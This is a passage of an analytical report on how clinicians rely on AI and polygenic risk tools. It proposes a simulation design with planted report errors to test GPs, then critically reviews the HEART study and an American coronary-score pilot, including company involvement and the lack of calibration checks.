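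GPT-4o is now an old model. OpenAI removed it from ChatGPT in February 2026 but still offers it to developers, according to the company's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. An assistant built on a newer model would presumably make fewer mistakes, but physicians might be less alert to them.

Software patients are also easier to interview than people. In *Human-Likeness is Multi-Dimensional*, Hosseinpourkhoshkbari, Huang and colleagues (2026) gave ten language models, including GPT-4o, the same questions that clinicians had asked actors in 21 consultations about breathing problems. Every model's answers stuck more closely to the question than the actors' did and contained fewer hesitations and filler words. A real patient who wanders off the subject may confuse the assistant more, or mention something important that nobody asked about. But the comparison used written answers, so it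 doesn't show how well the Spanish study's voice version imitated a patient.

Medsys AI is one of the authors' three listed affiliations and also provided the licence for the assistant. The blinded judges and the public release of the data limit how far the company's involvement could have distorted the results, but they do not correct for choices in the design. Comparing the assistant with physicians who could not look anything up favoured the product.

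### Adapting the design to a polygenic report

Nobody seems to have run a study like this with a polygenic tool, so the design below is a proposal. It uses bowel cancer because researchers could copy the format of a real report. *GP perspectives on genomics in primary care* reproduces one that Australian GPs received for their own patients in a trial.

The errors in the Spanish study occurred naturally, but researchers testing a polygenic score would have to plant them. The table gives three examples, each with a clue that a careful GP could find.

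| Planted fault | Clue available to the GP | Mistake to count |
|---|---|---|
| Miscalibrated score: the laboratory skips the ancestry adjustment, and the 84th percentile appears as the 98th | The report states that no adjustment was made | Referring a patient at average risk for colonoscopy instead of a stool test |
| Patient outside the validated group: the score has been tested only in Europeans | The report names the tested population, and the patient mentions having Ghanaian parents if asked about family | Using the score to choose between the two tests |
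| Forbidden use: a patient with rectal bleeding has a low score | The report says not to use the score to rule out cancer | Failing to investigate the bleeding |

Lennon and colleagues designed eMERGE's ancestry adjustment to prevent the first fault, and *Admixture-informed polygenic risk reporting using the ePRS framework* proposes another adjustment method.

For the second fault, a live conversation lets researchers see whether the GP asks about the patient's family origins at all, which a written case can't do.

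A subtler forbidden use would be applying the score to an outcome it was not designed to predict. A woman about to have radiotherapy for breast cancer could ask whether her high polygenic score means that the treatment will harm her more. *Immune and inflammatory radiogenomics of radiotherapy-induced normal-tissue toxicity* indicates that it does not, reporting no association between scores for developing cancer and harm from radiotherapy. Researchers would count how many GPs told her that the score could not answer her question.

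The size of the planted error matters. *Safety of human-AI cooperative decision-making within intensive care* (Festor, Nagendran and colleagues, 2025) reports a simulation with a mannequin in which 38 physicians received AI dose recommendations, some of them deliberately unsafe. The physicians said they would stop 83% of the unsafe recommendations, but also 29% of the safe ones. The unsafe doses were extreme, which probably made them easier to spot than a plausible but wrong percentile would be. Other features of the experiment would transfer well to tests of polygenic risk tools. The first recommendation was always safe, to establish some trust, and only two of the six were unsafe. The researchers also recorded requests for a second opinion, which for a GP could mean asking a genetics clinic before acting on the score.

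#### What to compare

For each faulty case, a computer would randomly assign the GP to see the polygenic report or not. GPs who did not see it would have the same patient and the same ordinary risk information. A polygenic report doesn't change with the GP's questions, so the fault would be identical in both conditions, which was not true of the Spanish assistant's mistakes.

A GP who hasn't seen the report can't agree with its percentile, so researchers would have to compare what GPs do with and without it. The hidden baseline would be essential because many GPs in the earlier simulations preferred colonoscopy for average-risk patients even without a polygenic score. Suppose 60% of GPs who saw the falsely high score referred the patient for colonoscopy, as did 45% of those who didn't see it. The report would then account for 15 percentage points, or a quarter of the referrals among GPs who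 saw it.

Some cases should have a sound report. Otherwise, a GP who ignores every score would appear careful. An expert panel would have to agree beforehand on what each sound report justified, which may be the hardest part of the design because there is little guidance on managing patients by their polygenic scores.

The judges should see only the GP's final plan, because a recording would reveal whether the GP had a report. Other researchers could use the recordings to check how the GP explained the result to the patient, for example whether the GP described a 98th-percentile score as "a 98% chance of cancer".

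If each GP encountered one faulty report that was visible and one that was hidden, and the rates were similar to those in the Spanish study, about 140 GPs would be enough. Recruiting that many seems feasible. *Scaling Multimodal Agentic AI in Medical Education* describes a British medical school that ran a consultation with a software patient for students and GPs at more than 70 general practices in a single morning.

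The same set-up could test a warning by adding it to a random selection of the visible faulty reports. If colonoscopy referrals were 60% without the warning, 50% with it, and 45% when the report was hidden, the warning would have removed two-thirds of the harm. Detecting the fall from 60% to 50% with 80% power would take nearly 390 consultations with the warning and as many without it.

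## Polygenic scores for heart disease in real clinics

The simulated consultations showed how clinicians use risk tools but little about polygenic scores. In two studies of heart disease, clinicians received polygenic results for their own patients and reported what they would do differently. This is direct evidence that clinicians respond to the scores, but it is weak evidence about over-reliance because neither study checked whether the scores justified the response.

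### HEART: the same risk with and without the score

HEART (Healthcare Evaluation of Absolute Risk Testing) involved 832 patients at 12 NHS general practices in north-east England and Cumbria. Fuat, Adlen and colleagues published the results in *A polygenic risk score added to a QRISK®2 cardiovascular disease risk calculator* (2024). The patients were aged 45 to 64, not taking statins, and attending a routine NHS Health Check. About 98% were white. The study had no control group.

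At the check, staff calculated each patient's QRISK2, the usual British estimate of the ten-year risk of a heart attack or stroke, and took blood for a DNA test. The company Genomics plc then combined the QRISK2 figure with a polygenic score. In simplified form, the calculation is

combined odds = QRISK2 odds × exp(β × z)

where z is the number of standard deviations by which the patient's score exceeds the average, and β is the score's effect size. Suppose each standard deviation multiplies the odds by 1.5. A patient with a QRISK2 of 8% would then have a combined risk of 11.5% if the score is one standard deviation above average, and 5.5% if it is one below.

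Clinicians received two estimates of the patient's ten-year risk, one with the polygenic score and one without, as in eMERGE's coronary reports, and discussed them with the patient. Because both estimates cover ten years, the clinician can compare them with the same treatment threshold.

### How many patients' risk moved, and in which direction

Genomics plc (2022) announced that 24% of participants had a clinically significant change in risk. That figure includes anyone whose estimate changed by at least half, so a rise from 2% to 3% counted. A stricter measure is whether a patient's risk crossed 10%, the level at which British guidelines normally recommend a statin. Forty-three patients (5%) moved above that level and 43 moved below it. As Hingorani points out, adding the score made no difference to statin eligibility for 90% of patients, and the total number eligible stayed the same.

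Swapping some patients for others could still be worthwhile if the new ones were at greater risk. Samani, Beeston and colleagues (2024), in *Polygenic risk score adds to a clinical risk score*, tested the same tool on stored blood samples from other Health Check patients, 195 of whom later had a heart attack, a stroke or another major cardiovascular event. The table compares four ways of identifying high-risk patients.

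| Rule | Future cases flagged, out of 195 | HEART patients flagged, out of 832 |
|---|---|---|
| QRISK2 of at least 10% | 120 | 161 |
| Combined risk of at least 10% | 122 | 161 |
| Either estimate at least 10% | 134 | 204 |
| QRISK2 of at least 8.3% | 134 | 216 |

Replacing QRISK2 with the combined estimate would have flagged only two more future cases, because it moved 14 of them above the threshold and 12 below it. Samani and colleagues therefore advise doctors to use the polygenic score mainly to raise a patient's risk estimate, and to keep treating anyone with a high QRISK2 as high-risk. The 12 cases don't prove that the lower estimates were wrong, since some people with a true risk of 8% fall ill. But the advice is a simple limit on use that would stop doctors from withholding a statin because of a low polygenic score.

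The last row of the table weakens the case for the test. Lowering the QRISK2 threshold to 8.3% would have found as many future cases without any DNA test, but would have labelled about 12 more of HEART's 832 patients as high-risk.

Samani and colleagues, some of whom work for Genomics plc, did not measure calibration because their study compared patients who had events with selected controls. Their results therefore suggest that the score carries useful information, but do not show that about 12% of patients with a combined risk of 12% would have an event.

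### What HEART's clinicians planned to do

The combined estimate was higher than the QRISK2 estimate for 388 patients. Clinicians planned to change care for 108 of them (28%), who made up 13% of everyone who received a result. Clinicians planned changes more often when the difference was large, doing so for 62 of the 132 patients (47%) whose estimate rose by more than two percentage points and 46 of the other 256 (18%).

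This pattern suggests that clinicians paid attention to the size of the change. But Genomics plc counts only 43 patients who rose above 10% and another 23 who were already above 10% and rose to 20% or more. Even if all 66 had a new plan, at least 42 planned changes were for patients who had crossed neither threshold. Some of these changes may have been only advice about diet or exercise, which does little harm if the score is wrong.

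The Health Research Authority's *The HEART Study and version 1.0*, the study's official summary, describes how the researchers obtained these figures. After discussing the result with the patient, the clinician recorded the care they would recommend based on the combined estimate and the care they would have recommended based on QRISK2 alone. By then the clinician had seen both numbers, which could have influenced the second answer. The researchers could have avoided this by having clinicians record their QRISK2-based plan before the genetic results arrived, which took a median of 60 days.

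Planned changes may also never happen. Samani and colleagues report that only about a quarter of patients identified as high-risk at NHS Health Checks are then prescribed a statin.

In 747 of 824 questionnaires (91%), clinicians agreed that the test would be straightforward to include in routine care. But only 48 clinicians took part, and they filled in one questionnaire per patient, so the answers of an enthusiast with many patients were counted many times. Of the 23 who answered a final questionnaire, 17 (74%) were likely to recommend the test to colleagues in other practices. Fuat and colleagues report in a conference abstract, *Patient and Primary Care Provider Experiences From an Implementation Study*, that 80% thought such tests could improve patients' health, and 68% thought this one could help them make decisions jointly with patients. None of these questions tested whether clinicians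 had understood the estimates.

### A coronary pilot with three physicians

Ntritsos, Ornan and colleagues (2025), in *Impact of polygenic risk score (PRS) for coronary artery disease*, describe a smaller American pilot that tested a coronary score on 150 patients with little obvious need for it. The patients, from three clinics in Maryland and New Jersey, had to be 18 to 55, with LDL cholesterol of at most 130 mg/dL and a ten-year coronary risk of at most 20%. Anyone with diabetes, coronary disease, chronic kidney failure or a previous stroke was ineligible. Two primary care physicians and a cardiologist viewed the results on a dashboard made by the company OpenDNA, then reported whether the score had influenced their decisions.

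| Physician's response | Patients |
|---|---|
| Educated the patient or raised awareness | 73 |
| Recommended lifestyle changes | 6 |
| Monitored the patient more closely | 6 |
| Reassured the patient that current care was appropriate | 5 |
| Recommended starting a statin | 4 |
| Considered more intensive statin treatment | 2 |
| Referred the patient for a scan of the heart's arteries | 1 |
| Other | 3 |
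| No influence | 50 |

Ntritsos and colleagues report that the score influenced decisions in 100 cases (67%). Almost three-quarters of these involved only education or awareness, and five patients were reassured. The other 22 patients (15% of all patients) had some other change to their care, including four (3%) who had a new recommendation for a statin. Nearly all the changes were towards more treatment, testing or advice, and the researchers list no patient whose treatment a physician stopped or reduced.

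The four statin recommendations deserve the most scrutiny, because Ntritsos and colleagues say that the physicians based them "solely on high PRS scores". AvertD's boxed warning forbids basing treatment on that test's result alone. The statin recommendations could still have been reasonable. *Polygenic Risk Scores in Cardiovascular Prevention*, a 2026 review, describes an analysis in which statins reduced the relative risk of coronary events by 48% in people at high genetic risk and by 13% in those at low genetic risk. But that analysis used a score with only 27 variants, so its results may not apply to OpenDNA's score.

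The dashboard may have made the scores look more alarming than they were. In a screenshot that Ntritsos and colleagues published, it labels the genetic risk of a patient at the 92nd percentile "very high". It gives the patient's lifetime risk as 6.9%, which is 36% above average. The average must therefore be about 5%, less than two percentage points lower. When the software adds the patient's other risk factors, the lifetime risk falls to 5.5%.

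An average lifetime risk of 5% also looks low. In the eMERGE analysis described earlier, 15% to 23% of adults developed coronary disease by age 75, depending on the method. Differences in the patients or the definition of disease could explain part of the gap, but the gap is still a good reason to check the tool's calibration. The researchers did not assess calibration or discrimination in the pilot, or analyse its results by ancestry.

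### What a changed decision proves

A changed decision shows that a clinician gave the score some weight, but not that the clinician was right to do so. Suppose 100 patients each have a QRISK2 of 8%, a polygenic tool raises every estimate to 12%, and their clinic offers statins at 10%. Clinicians plan a statin for 47 of them, the same rate at which plans changed in HEART for patients whose risk rose by more than two percentage points.

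If the tool is well calibrated for these patients, about 12 of the 100 would have a heart attack or stroke within ten years without treatment. If the score does not help predict their risk, perhaps because researchers developed it in a different population, about 8 would.

| | Well calibrated | Miscalibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Risk shown by the tool | 12% | 12% |
| True risk | 12% | 8% |
| Plans changed | 47 | 47 |
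| Appropriate reliance on the tool | 47 | 0 |
| Over-reliance | 0 | 47 |
| Under-reliance | 53 | 0 |
| Correctly left unchanged | 0 | 53 |

A study like HEART would report a 47% rate of changed management in both columns. If a more persuasive report raised the rate to 90%, the study would record the same improvement in both, even though the 43 additional patients given a statin would qualify for it only in the first column.

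Researchers could distinguish the two situations only by tracking the patients' later health. Distinguishing a true risk of 12% from one of 8% would require following more than 400 untreated patients for ten years, but HEART had only 132 patients whose risk rose by more than two points.

In the MI-GENES trial, also described in the 2026 review, researchers randomly assigned adults at intermediate risk to learn either their conventional risk or an estimate that included genetics. Six months later, those given the genetic estimate had lower LDL cholesterol, and more of them had started a statin. A ten-year follow-up suggested that they also had fewer major cardiovascular events. The trial provides better evidence than either clinic study because random assignment makes it likely that the genetic information caused the difference. It doesn't show whether doctors would avoid relying on a score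 that was wrong for a particular patient.

Trials now under way have the same gap. *Pragmatic trial assessing polygenic risk driven statin therapy for cardiovascular disease prevention* is the protocol for an Estonian trial that will randomly assign 2,700 people with high coronary scores to receive a statin or usual care, and count cardiovascular events over five years. It will test whether acting on a high score helps patients, but doctors will not choose who gets the drug. A trial registration reproduced by Syfrah describes a study that compares the actual prescriptions and heart tests of patients who receive an integrated risk report with those of a control group. The study's last patient visits are due in July 2029.

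### The case for asking about acceptance first

Companies with a commercial interest in the scores took part in both studies. Genomics plc developed the HEART tool and sponsored the study. OpenDNA funded the American pilot and employed six of its eight authors.

The researchers reasonably started with acceptance and feasibility, because a large trial measuring patients' health would waste money if practices could not deliver the test or clinicians ignored it. The European Society of Cardiology doesn't recommend routine use of polygenic scores, partly because of a lack of evidence on how to fit them into ordinary care. HEART helped to fill that gap, since the laboratory produced a result from every blood sample and returned 93% of the reports within 90 days. The Society's commentary calls the study a valuable first step. Ntritsos and colleagues say they aimed to explore how physicians took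 up and interpreted the score, not to establish cause and effect.

The HEART study was a first step, but Genomics plc presented it as more than that. In a 2024 press release, reprinted by DAIC as *Genomics plc Publishes Clinical Trial Results Demonstrating Successful Integration and Clinical Utility*, the company said that HEART met three criteria suggested by the American Heart Association, including efficacy. HEART could not establish efficacy because it had no control group and no data on later heart attacks or strokes. Its chief investigator, Ahmet Fuat, was more careful in the same release, saying that he believed the approach could save lives but that such a short study could not show it.

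Company funding may affect what researchers choose to count, even when the counts are correct. A company that sells a score has much more reason to show that clinicians act on it than to find out when they shouldn't.

### What clinicians know and ask for

The clinicians in both studies had agreed to try the scores, and Ntritsos and colleagues acknowledge that the physicians in their study were interested in genetics. *GP perspectives on genomics in primary care* (2026) gives a somewhat broader picture, although its interviews mainly concern cancer. Researchers interviewed 30 Australian GPs between 2019 and 2023. Eighteen had received polygenic reports about their own patients, and ten had no experience of the scores.

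Most GPs thought general practice was the right place for polygenic testing, but they wanted more education, clear referral pathways and guidelines endorsed by a national body. One said, "I would use it according to guidelines". Relying on guidelines is sensible for a doctor who can't check a score, but it makes their wording very important. If a guideline recommends a score without stating which patients it works for, a GP could follow it faithfully and still over-rely on the result.

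One GP who had taken part in a polygenic trial imagined telling a patient "you're okay for prostate cancer and bowel cancer" before moving on to the patient's smoking. The GP meant to show how a report could encourage healthier habits, but no polygenic score justifies such reassurance. Another GP wanted to wait ten years and see how many people developed cancer before concluding that testing saved lives, the kind of evidence HEART could not provide.

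Even genetics specialists feel underprepared to use polygenic scores. For *Preparing healthcare providers to use polygenic risk scores* (2026), Clark, Wallingford and colleagues held focus groups and interviews with 25 genetic counsellors and five clinical geneticists, most of them in Australia. All had experience with polygenic scores or some education about them. They wanted to know more about how researchers build and test the scores, how a patient's ancestry affects the result, and how far to trust a score when the patient's data lacks some of the variants. Many saw the lack of clinical guidelines as a major obstacle.

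Most participants thought a general grasp of the statistics was enough, and preferred practical help such as sample explanations, role-play and short online modules. Such training would probably improve conversations with patients, but it might not help a clinician spot a faulty result. One counsellor described asking a laboratory why it had classified a seemingly very high score as moderate. A GP who sees one polygenic report a month would be less likely to notice such a discrepancy or know whom to call.

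Training might help. Clark and colleagues point out that earlier courses on polygenic scores raised clinicians' confidence and self-rated knowledge, but that nobody has evaluated how the courses affected clinical care. Evidence for the compulsory training of AvertD users is similarly limited.

### Whether anyone measured failure to override a misleading score

No study in a real clinic appears to have measured how often clinicians fail to override a misleading polygenic score. HEART and the American pilot counted changed plans, and eMERGE counted follow-up actions, but none of the three judged whether those decisions were right.

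HEART included at least two faulty results. The official summary reports that two had to be corrected after the patient's appointment, but not what was wrong with them, whether a clinician noticed, or whether anyone's care changed in the meantime. Two cases are too few to show how often clinicians catch mistakes, but a record of what happened would have been useful.

The study was also poorly suited to testing whether clinicians are more cautious when a score may not apply well to the patient. Only about 20 of the 832 participants were not white, too few for a meaningful comparison.

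Researchers could study over-reliance in ordinary practice without planting errors. Clinicians would record a plan based on QRISK2 at the health check, then a second plan when the genetic result arrived. Each report would state whether researchers had validated the score in people of similar ancestry to the patient. If similar changes in estimated risk led clinicians to change their plans as often for patients outside the validated population as for those within it, they would probably be ignoring the stated limits.
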